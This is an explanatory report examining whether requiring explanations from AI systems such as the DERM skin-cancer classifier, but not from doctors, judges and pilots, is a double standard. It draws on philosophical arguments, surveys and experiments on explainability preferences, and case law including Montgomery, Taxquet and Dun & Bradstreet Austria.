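# Whether demanding explanations from AI but not from human experts is a double standard

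## The argument and the terms it depends on

Many people hold that nobody should rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system for important decisions until someone can explain how it reaches them. Some philosophers call this a double standard because, in their view, human experts are just as opaque, yet people still rely on doctors, judges and pilots. The dispute spans medicine, criminal justice and lending, and it remains unresolved. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* tallied thirty-four publications on whether AI in the clinic must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

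### A skin lesion, a dermatologist and a classifier

When a family doctor in the south-east of England finds a suspicious mole and refers the patient urgently, the older route is for a dermatologist to examine the mole, in person or in a photograph. On the newer route, a member of staff photographs it through a special lens on a smartphone and uploads the picture to DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), a product of the London company Skin Analytics. According to NICE, the body that assesses treatments and devices for the National Health Service (NHS), an algorithm that does not update itself in use then assigns the lesion one of seven labels, from melanoma to benign, and chooses the more severe label if the lesion has features of more than one type. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. If it is benign, the service can discharge the patient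 with the result and advice on what to watch for, without a dermatologist looking at the mole. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all 18 NHS trusts in the region are introducing DERM from autumn 2026.

If the patient asks the dermatologist why the mole is harmless, they can expect reasons, such as a regular border and even colour. But no dermatologist could explain how their eye and brain arrived at that verdict. The border and colour may have settled the matter, or the dermatologist may have known at a glance and found the reasons afterwards. The patient receives a label and advice from DERM.

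How often each of them is right is an easier thing to ask. NICE's committee looked at one study in which DERM caught 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists working from photographs caught 97.0%, and another in which DERM caught 96.0% and dermatologists in face-to-face appointments 93.8%. Neither study tested whether the two were equivalent, but the committee found no evidence that DERM misses more. (It was a good deal worse than the face-to-face dermatologists at clearing harmless lesions: 45.0% against 77.4%.)

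NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends that patients give informed consent before the AI system DERM analyses their pictures, that a clinician give a second reading for patients with black or brown skin, and that hospitals collect data on the results. The recommendations do not include an explanation of each individual result. Anyone who thinks they should has to say why a dermatologist need not give an equivalent explanation.

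The difficulty with DERM's label comes from the way engineers build such systems. A neural network is a large array of simple units with weighted links between them. Nobody writes its rules. Training adjusts the weights, over many examples, until the outputs are mostly right. Anyone with access to the network can read off every weight, but may have no idea what the weights mean. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, imagine a network that takes in 1,200 pixel values, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀, and separates pictures with dogs in them from pictures without. Its inner units combine pixels into higher-level features, and one of the decisive features might be

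x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

Some of these combinations correspond to an edge or a colour pattern. Often nobody can say what a combination stands for, even though the network sorts the pictures correctly.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues write in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* that most medical AI devices remain black boxes to patients, physicians and even their developers. Members of the same team audited melanoma classifiers and found that they use many of the features dermatologists trust, such as pigmentation patterns, but sometimes rely on medically irrelevant ones. A correct label can therefore depend on a feature that will mislead the classifier with the next patient. The University of Washington MSTP, which trains two of the researchers, added in *New Paper in Nature Biomedical Engineering* (2024) that human dermatologists have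 the same fault.

### Opacity, explanation and double standards

A decision process is opaque when the people who need to judge it cannot know, or cannot understand, what actually caused the decision. It is transparent when they can do both. Opacity and transparency depend on the person and the purpose, so a system may be transparent enough for an engineer looking for a fault but opaque to the patient.

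Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, distinguishes three degrees of opacity. Opacity is shallow when the person affected by a decision does not know the reason for it but the institution's staff could find out, as when a bank rejects a credit card application without explanation. It is standard when the experts do not know either, and deep when they could not find out even with their best efforts. A duty to disclose therefore remedies shallow opacity but not deep opacity.

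Müller also quotes two older definitions of opacity. For the philosopher Paul Humphreys, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning everything about the process that bears on what one can know through it. For Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, it is opaque if the person cannot access and survey all the steps of the justification. On Humphreys's definition, a judge's mind is opaque to everyone, including the judge. On the second definition, the judge may be fairly transparent, because a written ruling sets out the steps of a justification for anyone to check, regardless of what went on in the judge's head. It is therefore easier to show that humans and machines are equally opaque if opacity concerns causes than if it concerns justifications.

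"Explanation" is just as ambiguous. A reason-giving explanation gives the considerations for a decision, as doctors and judges do. A doctor might point to a mole's irregular border. A design-level explanation describes how the parts of a system work together to produce its output. Either can be post hoc, meaning that the decider or a second system constructs it after the decision. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names the factors that actually produced the decision. A clear, plausible and medically sensible explanation can still be unfaithful.

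The classifier in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* first predicts which of the visual characteristics familiar to dermatologists are present, then diagnoses melanoma if it has detected at least two. An explanation that cites those characteristics is faithful to the second step, because they do produce the diagnosis. It doesn't explain how the network gets from pixels to characteristics, a step the network learned from examples.

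A double standard means asking more of one party than of another when no relevant difference between them justifies it. If there is a good reason for the inequality, the standards are merely different. Airline pilots, for example, must meet stricter licensing rules than weekend flyers to protect passengers. It would be a double standard if women had to meet stricter rules than men for the same licence. The literature uses the term inconsistently. Günther and Kasirzadeh say they defend "a double standard of transparency", but they mean an unequal standard with good reasons behind it. In this report's terms, they deny that there is a double standard.

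### The argument in numbered premises

With the terms fixed, the argument runs as follows.

1. People rely on human experts without access to the cognitive processes behind their decisions.
2. Human experts are at least as opaque as opaque AI systems.
3. No other difference between human experts and AI systems justifies asking more of the AI systems.
4. So it is a double standard to refuse to rely on AI systems until someone can explain them, while relying on human experts whom nobody can explain in that way.

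Premise 1 seems to only describe what people do, and the trials of DERM supply an example. In one trial, the researchers scored the machine's assessments of lesions that had not been biopsied by treating a single dermatologist's diagnosis as the correct answer. NICE's committee worried that this might bias the result. But describing what people do doesn't establish whether they are right to do it. Premise 2 is the equal opacity claim, and most of the psychology in the debate bears on it. Premise 3 is the easiest of the three to refute because it makes a claim about every remaining difference between a person and a machine, so a single good counterexample is enough to disprove it.

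Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) made the argument in its current form in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They were criticizing several official proposals, including a report that year by a committee of the British House of Lords. The committee held that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if that meant delaying the use of neural networks for some purposes. Zerilli and colleagues argued that human decision-makers in medicine, law and finance cannot meet that requirement either, because stating reasons is different from revealing the process that led to a decision. They warned that insisting on the requirement would most harm the fields with the most to gain from AI, which would have to settle for simpler systems that make worse decisions.

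Their position is more moderate than its reputation. They support a legal right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions and object only to the kind of explanation some regulators have in mind. They think the sort of reasons people give one another should be enough. They also argue for premise 3. One possible difference between algorithms and people is reach, since a single algorithm can decide millions of people's cases. They reply that a supreme court binds a whole country, and that greater reach means higher stakes, which should raise the standard for any decision-maker. They reject two other possible differences as well, that people face sanctions and that they often decide in groups. Their one exception is that regulators could probably justify a stricter standard for AI if it became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

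The argument has since become common in medical ethics. According to *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023), one of the standard criticisms of explainability rules is that they are ad hoc if human medical decisions are often opaque too.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill (2024) reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones. The second is that, if so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken. Together they imply that the concern is mistaken. Hill grants the first premise, which restates the equal opacity claim, and attacks the second.

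The short version is easier to work with, but its second premise relies on two assumptions. Getting from "AI is as transparent as people are" to "AI is transparent enough" requires assuming that people are transparent enough and that nothing else about AI calls for more transparency. The four-line version states the second assumption as premise 3 and doesn't need the first.

### Lowering one standard or raising the other

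That first assumption matters because a double standard can be removed in two ways. One is to ask less of AI. The NHS could accept DERM on its results alone, as it accepts a dermatologist. The other is to ask more of people. Dermatologists could record which features they relied on, regularly read test images with known diagnoses, and let patients see their error rates. Hill's two-premise version allows only the first way, because it concludes that the concern about AI is a mistake. If the human standard has always been too low, the concern about AI may be sound, and the mistake is not having the same concern about people.

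Zerilli and colleagues argue that the standard should depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. For low-stakes decisions, they would accept accreditation, such as a degree for a person or a certificate for a machine. For high-stakes decisions, such as those in medical screening and parole, they also want continuing checks on performance, which may include independent reviews and published reasons. Applying this principle evenly could well mean more scrutiny for some human experts than they now get.

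But the human standard can only be raised so far. Nobody can give a design-level explanation of a dermatologist's brain, so a rule that demanded one from every decider would bar dermatologists from practising. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention a further limit in passing: people have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive forms of transparency, and machines don't. One can still make the more modest demand that both provide stated reasons, records and measured results.

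### Where critics attack each premise

Critics of premise 1 reply that people do not rely on experts blindly, since licences, track records and duties to give reasons partly make up for being unable to see into an expert's mind.

Two replies address premise 2. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues that we can understand human decisions better than AI decisions because we know the social norms behind human ones. Other philosophers add that people who give a reason commit themselves to it, and so become easier to predict.

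Premise 3 has drawn the most varied objections. Hill holds that the opaque processes in humans are more stable, uniform and safe than those in AI systems. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that people are more responsible for the decisions of algorithms than for those of other people, because they design algorithms and can change them. Another objection is that a doctor who makes an error can face dismissal, disgrace or prison, while a classifier cannot. The last is that institutions owe reasons to the people whose health, liberty or money they decide about, and may have none to give if they hand the decision to a system nobody can explain.

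## Whether people ask more of AI than of human experts

Anyone who alleges a double standard needs evidence that people treat humans and machines differently. Zerilli and colleagues suspected that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Researchers have since tested parts of this hypothesis.

Studies of this question have measured three different things. Felt understanding is how well people think they know how a doctor or an algorithm reaches a decision. Stated demand is whether people say, when asked, that a decision should come with an explanation. Actual use is what people do when they have a real choice. Someone can find an algorithm mysterious, say in a survey that somebody should explain it, and use it anyway, so a result about one doesn't carry over to the others.

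### Felt understanding

Most people would say they know how a zip works. When asked to write down, step by step, how the slider joins the teeth, many can't, and they then rate their understanding lower than before. Psychologists treat the drop as a measure of how much people had overestimated what they knew.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge applied this method to medicine in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (2021). They ran five preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. In the first experiment, some participants rated how well they understood how a doctor examines skin scans for cancer, and others rated how well they understood how an algorithm does. All then wrote out the steps and rated their understanding again. Ratings fell in both groups, but they fell further for the doctor.

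The next two experiments compared the ratings directly. Participants believed they understood doctors' decisions better than algorithms', and this belief made them more reluctant to use an algorithm. In the last two experiments, the researchers tried to close the gap by showing some participants a short explanation of how the diagnosis works. One version was a diagram in which the patient photographs a mole, the algorithm compares the picture with a library of harmless and cancerous moles, and the result is "low risk" or "high risk".

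In one of these two experiments, participants who had seen no explanation were 0.57 points less willing to use an algorithm than a doctor, on a seven-point scale. Among those who had seen one, the difference was 0.01. In the other experiment, the explanation narrowed the gap in felt understanding between the algorithm and the doctor to 0.22 points, but the gap in willingness only shrank from 1.08 points to 0.58. Those participants therefore had some reason besides felt understanding to prefer the doctor.

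Cadario and colleagues also ran a field study in which Google displayed advertisements for a skin cancer app 14,013 times. The first advertisement stated only that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The second added that it does so by comparing their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. People clicked on the first 3.29% of the time and on the second 6.36%.

Such a large effect from a few words should worry both sides of the dispute. Patients can't learn from the diagram or the advertisement how the algorithm measures similarity or how often it is wrong. After reading them, patients feel better informed but are no better able to catch a mistake. If people overrate how well they understand doctors, a simple picture can lead them to do the same with algorithms.

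A second set of experiments, by Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues, looked at why the illusion is stronger for human experts. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* (Young, 2022), an article for the British Psychological Society, describes the work. Participants read about a human expert or an algorithm that judged a defendant's risk of reoffending, looked for disease in an MRI scan, or picked a candidate from video interviews. In all three cases, those who read about the human felt they understood the process better. Other participants had to explain the process before rating their understanding of it. Their ratings were lower for both, especially for the human expert, and in some cases the difference between human and algorithm disappeared.

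Bonezzi and colleagues think people project their own way of thinking onto human experts. They tested this by telling some participants that non-experts find it easy to judge the risk of reoffending. Those participants then felt they understood the human expert better, but their ratings of the algorithm didn't change. In another experiment, participants who had to think about how they differed from a radiologist felt they understood the radiologist less, but thinking about how they differed from an algorithm didn't reduce how well they felt they understood it.

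These results support Zerilli and colleagues' hypothesis for ordinary members of the public, but they don't establish the equal opacity claim. A patient who finds they can't describe how a radiologist reads a scan learns that their own knowledge is limited, which doesn't show how well radiologists know their own reasons. The gap also disappeared in only some of Bonezzi's cases, so part of the difference people report may be real. Zerilli and colleagues were also criticizing legislators and regulators, who may have had reasons for their proposals that an online volunteer never considers.

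Young suggests a reason for trusting experts that doesn't depend on an illusion. Becoming a judge takes years of competition, so people may infer from a judge's career that the judge has a sound way of deciding, even if they don't know what it is. Young adds that good evidence of an algorithm's past performance would reassure people in the same way.

### Stated demand for explanations

People tell researchers that they want AI to be explainable. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 participants in Britain and the United States. The researchers asked participants how important it was for an AI system to be interpretable, meaning that people can understand how it reaches its decisions. In one study, participants rated this importance from 1 to 5 for twenty real uses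 of AI. Parole decisions ranked highest, with a median of 5, and organizing photographs ranked lowest, with a median of 2. Participants cared more about interpretability when the stakes were high and when the AI was handing out something scarce, such as vaccines or jobs. They showed no significant difference in concern between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person.

But when participants had to trade explainability against accuracy, on average they favoured accuracy. The researchers showed them a slider with a completely accurate but unexplainable AI at one end and a completely explainable but inaccurate one at the other. Participants moved it further towards accuracy when stakes were high and resources scarce, the same conditions under which they had rated interpretability most important.

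The slider probably exaggerates the preference for accuracy, since few people would want a fully explained system that is "not at all accurate". Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made it more attractive. But they asked only about AI, which is a bigger limitation for the question of a double standard, because a participant who insists on explanations for an AI's parole decisions may insist on them just as firmly for a parole board's.

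Two citizens' juries in England gave people more time and a more realistic choice. A citizens' jury is a small group, chosen to resemble the population, that hears expert witnesses and deliberates before voting. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on juries of 18 people each in Manchester and Coventry, which sat for five days in February 2019. Jurors chose between three hypothetical systems in four situations. The least accurate system was less accurate than human experts, the middle one matched them, and the third was more accurate. The 36 jurors voted as follows.

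| Situation | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Selecting offenders for rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two medical cases, jurors wanted the right answer quickly and thought the reasons could come later. One group said of the kidneys, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". But rejected job applicants could use an explanation to improve their next application, and jurors doubted that any job had a single best candidate. In the criminal case, many doubted that an AI could judge whether someone would reoffend. They also thought an explanation would help the police and the offender talk about the decision.

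Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), helped commission the juries. The jurors considered whether human and AI decisions should require similar explanations. According to the ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019), only one juror thought AI decisions needed explaining in situations where a human would not normally explain theirs. Where humans usually do explain their decisions, most jurors wanted AI explanations to resemble human ones.

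This is the most direct evidence on whether people apply a double standard, and nearly all the jurors held AI and human experts to the same standard. However, it comes from only 36 people, and the ICO concedes that the emphasis on accuracy may have led them to overlook the purpose of explanations. Van der Veer and colleagues note another weakness in the choice of witnesses. The medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney, but the other cases included only recruiters and criminal justice experts who would use the systems, with no rejected applicants or offenders.

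The jurors were consistent in that they took current human practice as the benchmark. If doctors explain too little, a jury that asks no more of AI than of doctors will ask too little of both. The ICO heard a version of this objection when it discussed the results with people from industry. Some of them thought it unwarranted to expect more detail from AI than from people. Others replied that people tend to give explanations that make them look good and don't reflect how they decided, so AI should do better.

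Other surveys of patients had the opposite result from the juries. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023 for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*. Of those who answered the question, 70.2% preferred a highly accurate AI with a comprehensible decision path to a more accurate AI without one. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a 2026 paper, cites a survey of dermatology patients with a similar result. According to its summary, explainability accounted for 26.6% of the patients' preferences and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%, and 41.6% would not rely on an AI if neither they nor their clinician could trace its decisions.

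The most likely reason for the conflict is that the groups faced different losses of accuracy in return for an explanation. Jurors who wanted a full explanation had to accept 20 more wrong decisions in every hundred. Busch and colleagues asked patients to choose between "high" and "higher" accuracy, with no figures, so patients may have thought they would lose little by choosing comprehensibility. In a Danish survey, *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, explanation carried 27.3% of the weight in respondents' choices and the AI's performance only 6.6%, but respondents similarly had little to lose, since none of the systems on offer performed worse than a doctor. Jurors also spent days listening to experts, while patients filled in a form. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the accuracy loss from the effect of the deliberation.

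Respondents in the Danish survey gave the most weight, 46.8%, to having a physician responsible for the decision. Busch and colleagues found that 72.9% of patients wanted doctors and AI to make diagnoses together, with the doctor having the final say. Many patients may care more about who is responsible for the AI than about how it works.

A larger experiment found the same contrast between medicine and other fields, but it was much weaker. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people to imagine choosing a system for an organization. The options had the same accuracy levels as those in the juries. The odds of leaning towards accuracy were 1.67 to 1.88 times as high for diagnosing an eye disease as for hiring, credit or criminal justice. But the field, the wording and whether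 participants had to justify their choice together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may expect less transparency in medicine even from human doctors, or may doubt that they would understand an explanation. Either would fit the jurors' use of human practice as the benchmark.

### Actual use

People's answers about hypothetical systems are a poor guide to what they will do with real ones. The advertisements for the skin cancer app came closer to measuring use, but clicking on an advertisement requires much less trust than relying on an app to check a mole. Researchers have come closer still by building a working product or paying people for their decisions.

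Penn State's *To explain or not* (2026) tested a fake dating website on 227 single Americans. The site promised each participant five "top picks" and then delivered two, five or ten. Participants could ask for more information about their results. Those who got five trusted the site without any explanation. A short explanation increased trust among those who got ten, while those who got only two needed a more detailed one.

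So people wanted an explanation when something surprised them, even if the surprise was pleasant. Joseph Walther, a co-author who has studied how people react when others defy their expectations, thinks they may be less willing to ask a person for one. Asking someone why they behaved as they did is intrusive and can be awkward, whereas nobody minds questioning a machine. The experiment had no human matchmaker, so it didn't test this. If Walther is right, though, some of the extra demand on AI arises because it is easier to question rather than because people hold it to a higher standard. A patient may want an explanation from a dermatologist as much as from DERM but be too polite to ask the dermatologist for one.

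People who use AI to make decisions about others can have reasons to want less explanation. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* describes an experiment in which online participants acted as loan officers deciding on $10,000 loans. Some received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar if the borrower repaid. Before deciding, they could choose to see an AI's prediction and an explanation of it. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the prediction but less eager to see the explanation. Harvard D3 reports that in a version that drew attention to fairness checks, these participants were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanation.

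The borrower profiles included race and gender. When the researchers replaced these with arbitrary details, the difference between the two groups almost vanished. The participants seem to have avoided explanations that might force them to notice they were profiting from discrimination, rather than disliking explanations in general. A lender's lack of interest in an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the borrower doesn't need one.

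### Whether the cause of the demand discredits it

Even if the illusion of understanding were the only reason people ask more of AI, the demand could still be justified after they realized how little they understand their doctors. Similarly, a patient might check the dose on every prescription because of a groundless suspicion of the pharmacist. Checking could still be worthwhile, depending on how often pharmacists make mistakes and how much harm those mistakes do.

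The experiments weaken one possible defence of a higher standard for AI, which is that people need explanations from a machine but not from their doctor because they already know how their doctor thinks. They probably know less about this than they believe. But people also have reasons for wanting explanations from AI that don't depend on any belief about how doctors or bank managers think. In the workshops reported in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), participants wanted explanations so that they could find errors, such as wrong data behind a poor credit score, and expose discrimination. One American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Participants also wanted to know what to change before applying again.

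But these reasons also apply to human decisions. Someone appealing against a bank manager's refusal also needs to know the grounds for it. The reasons can therefore justify asking AI for explanations, but not for more than people have to give. To justify asking for more, a critic has to point to a relevant difference between AI and people, and premise 3 denies that there is one.

Dispelling the illusion could make a patient worry less about DERM or question the dermatologist more. An experiment on hiring suggests that comparing people with AI can have both effects. In *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* (University of Exeter), Florian Stoeckel and colleagues describe a survey of more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. They asked respondents how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from AI and from human recruiters when applying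 for a public-sector job, and varied which question came first. Respondents who were asked about AI first worried more about human recruiters, while those asked about human recruiters first worried less about AI.

The survey dealt with discrimination rather than explanation, but it is relevant to how the double standard argument persuades people. Respondents became less worried about AI without learning anything about how well any hiring system works. In the university's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, Stoeckel warns that people who want the public to accept AI may dwell on human failings instead of showing that a particular system is fair. The double standard argument also draws attention to human failings, and that alone could make people more comfortable with AI, even if one of the argument's premises were false.

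## What doctors, judges and pilots must explain, and what the law asks of AI

Premise 1 holds that people rely on human experts without access to the cognitive processes behind their decisions. But doctors, judges and pilots have duties to explain or record what they decide, even after they qualify. These duties vary in who can enforce them, when they apply, and how closely the required explanation or record reflects the thinking behind the decision.

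### Doctors

Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in a Scottish hospital in 1999. Her obstetrician knew there was a 9–10% chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, but didn't tell her. The obstetrician thought serious harm unlikely and expected most women who heard of the risk to ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he survived with severe disabilities.

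In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would.

Patients therefore learn a good deal about a treatment before they agree to it, but a surgeon can fulfil the duty by accurately describing two operations without explaining why they favour one. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court held that doctors need not mention a treatment they consider unreasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion would support them. The duty does not cover diagnosis, which British courts judge by the standards of competent doctors, so a dermatologist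 who calls a mole harmless has no duty under *Montgomery* to explain how they know.

Medical records come a little closer to the doctor's reasoning. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, requires them to record their relevant findings, their decisions and what they told the patient, at the time or as soon as possible afterwards. The patient, a colleague or a court can read the notes later. The doctor writes them before anyone knows how the case will turn out, so they are harder to fit to the outcome than an explanation given in court two years later. But they are still the doctor's own account, and a note that a mole had a regular border doesn't show whether the border decided the diagnosis.

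Doctors must explain the most when something has gone wrong. They must then tell the patient what happened and the likely effects. Patients whose treatment goes well may never hear why the doctor chose it, and few ask.

### Judges and juries

Judges have to explain themselves far more fully. The European Court of Human Rights summarized the requirement in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010). For a trial to be fair, professional judges must state the grounds for their decision clearly enough to show that they have addressed the essential issues, although they need not answer every argument. Giving reasons shows both sides that the court has listened to them, and it forces judges to rely on objective arguments. It also makes appeals possible because, as Zerilli and colleagues point out, nobody can appeal against a decision without knowing its basis.

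A judge's reasons must justify the decision but need not report what caused it. Zerilli and colleagues describe judges who decide what outcome would be fair, find no precedent for it, and search older cases until they can extract a justification. The resulting explanation is post hoc, but it may still be good law. An appeal court examines whether the stated reasons support the ruling, but it cannot find out whether they produced it.

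Some parts of a judgment are also very hard to challenge. When the law leaves a judge a choice, as it often does in sentencing, the judge may list the relevant factors and say how much weight they gave each one without explaining how they chose those weights. Zerilli and colleagues call judicial discretion "a quintessential black box". They cite *House v The King* (1936), in which the High Court of Australia held that appeal judges may not replace a sentence merely because they would have chosen a different one. They must find an error, such as reliance on an irrelevant fact, or a result so unreasonable that the sentencing judge must have made one.

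Appeal courts are just as reluctant to reject a trial judge's view of which witness was telling the truth, because the trial judge saw the witnesses in person, but they can do so when other evidence is strong enough. In another Australian case, *Fox v Percy* (2003), a horse rider and the driver of a van each said the other had been on the wrong side of the road. The trial judge believed the rider. The appeal judges overturned the decision because the van's skid marks were on the correct side of the road, and they didn't need to find out why the trial judge had found the rider convincing. Many litigants never have an appeal heard, since they often need the higher court's permission to appeal.

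Juries decide some of the most serious cases, and in many countries they give no reasons for their verdicts. In October 2003, Richard Taxquet went on trial in Liège with seven other people for the murder of a senior Belgian politician. The presiding judge put 32 questions to the jury. Four were about whether Taxquet was guilty of the murder and of attempting to murder the victim's partner, and whether each crime was premeditated. The jury answered "yes" to all four, and the court sentenced him to twenty years in prison.

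Belgian law at the time did not require jurors to explain how they had become convinced. A notice in large type in the deliberation room said this and told them they only had to answer the question "Are you inwardly convinced?"

Taxquet complained to the European Court of Human Rights, and in 2009 a panel of seven judges agreed that the verdict should have come with reasons. The case then went to the court's Grand Chamber of seventeen judges, where the British, Irish and French governments defended juries that give no reasons. The Irish government argued that the secrecy of a jury's deliberations and the absence of reasons belong together, and asked how a system centuries older than the European Convention on Human Rights could now violate it.

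The Grand Chamber held that the Convention doesn't require jurors to give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. Other safeguards can make up for the lack of reasons, including the judge's directions, precise questions and a right of appeal. In an earlier case against Maurice Papon, a French wartime official, the jury had answered 768 questions, and the court had accepted these as an adequate substitute for reasons. The jury in Taxquet's case answered four questions about him, which left him with almost no idea why it had found him guilty. He also had no full appeal, so the court ruled in his favour.

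One judge who agreed with the result warned, in an opinion reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, that requiring reasons would undermine the existence of the jury system. Spain is a counterexample. Its juries list the facts they consider proved and not proved, and briefly explain which evidence persuaded them. The European Court of Human Rights surveyed ten European countries with traditional juries and found that juries generally gave no reasons, except in Spain and the Swiss canton of Geneva. Belgium had changed its law by the time of the judgment, and its courts now have to state the main reasons for a verdict.

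Judges still disagreed about how much a jury can leave unexplained in a fair trial. In *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights considered the conviction of a mother who had killed her children. Psychiatrists had concluded that she could not control her actions, but the jury held her criminally responsible without saying why. The court found no violation. Seven judges dissented, arguing that the lack of reasons failed the test in *Taxquet*.

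### Pilots

Pilots explain very little in flight, even when they break the rules. In the United States, the captain may break any flight rule to the extent an emergency requires, and must send a written report only if the Federal Aviation Administration asks for one.

On 15 January 2009, a flock of geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 soon after it left LaGuardia Airport in New York. Captain Chesley Sullenberger had about three and a half minutes to get the aircraft down. When air traffic controllers offered him runways, he replied in a few words that he couldn't reach them and would come down in the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

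The National Transportation Safety Board later produced a fuller account. Its investigators studied the airliner's two recorders, one for cockpit sounds and the other for data such as speed, altitude and engine power. They also interviewed the pilots and had other pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator. Those who turned back immediately often reached a runway, but the attempt failed when the investigators added 35 seconds for recognizing the problem and choosing what to do. The investigators concluded that landing on the river had offered the best chance of survival.

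The investigation shows that one can assess much about an expert's decision without access to the expert's mind. Sullenberger could give his reasons, but the case for his decision didn't depend on the accuracy of his memory, because the simulations tested the alternative. They would also have exposed a bad decision, even if he had explained it convincingly.

Under international rules, the sole purpose of air accident investigations is to prevent further accidents, and the rules expressly exclude assigning blame. Pilots therefore have less reason to hide a mistake from investigators than a defendant has to hide one from a court. But flight recorders capture only what pilots say and do. If a captain silently misreads an instrument, investigators have to infer it from the controls the captain moved next. Nobody listens to most cockpit recordings, because the recorder overwrites them, typically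 after two hours, or after 25 hours on many newer airliners.

### Automated decisions under data protection law

None of these duties gives anyone access to an expert's cognitive processes, so premise 1 is true as worded. But the doctors, judges and pilots whom people trust do provide reasons, records or both, which others can test. Any double standard must therefore lie in asking AI for something beyond this.

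The European Union (EU) has the best-known legal rules on the subject. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs what organizations may do with personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

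Recital 71 of the GDPR says that people should be able to obtain an explanation of an automated decision, but it is part of the introductory text, which guides interpretation and isn't binding. Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation. Article 15 says that people may obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years over whether these passages added up to a right to an explanation.

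A phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month mobile contract to a woman known in the proceedings as CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her uncreditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and supplied a score that indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value Dun & Bradstreet had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding twelve months so that she could check the calculation.

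In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK had a right to an explanation. However complex its system is, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a form she can understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. CK must be able to tell which of her data the company used and how. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data.

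This is much closer to the kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues recommended than to the kind they feared. They worried that the GDPR might require companies to reveal the inner workings of their systems, and quoted draft official guidance under which companies should provide a complex mathematical explanation if experts needed one to verify a decision. Under the final guidance, which the Court of Justice of the European Union followed, companies do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

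But the words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, which no judge has to provide. Dun & Bradstreet could not satisfy the ruling by describing a sensible way to assess CK's credit if it had really assessed her in another way. A judge who thinks of the best legal argument only after deciding the case can publish that argument and leave out the reasons that led to the decision.

A company also cannot simply keep its method secret. Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right to know. Most European juries, by comparison, can keep their deliberations entirely secret.

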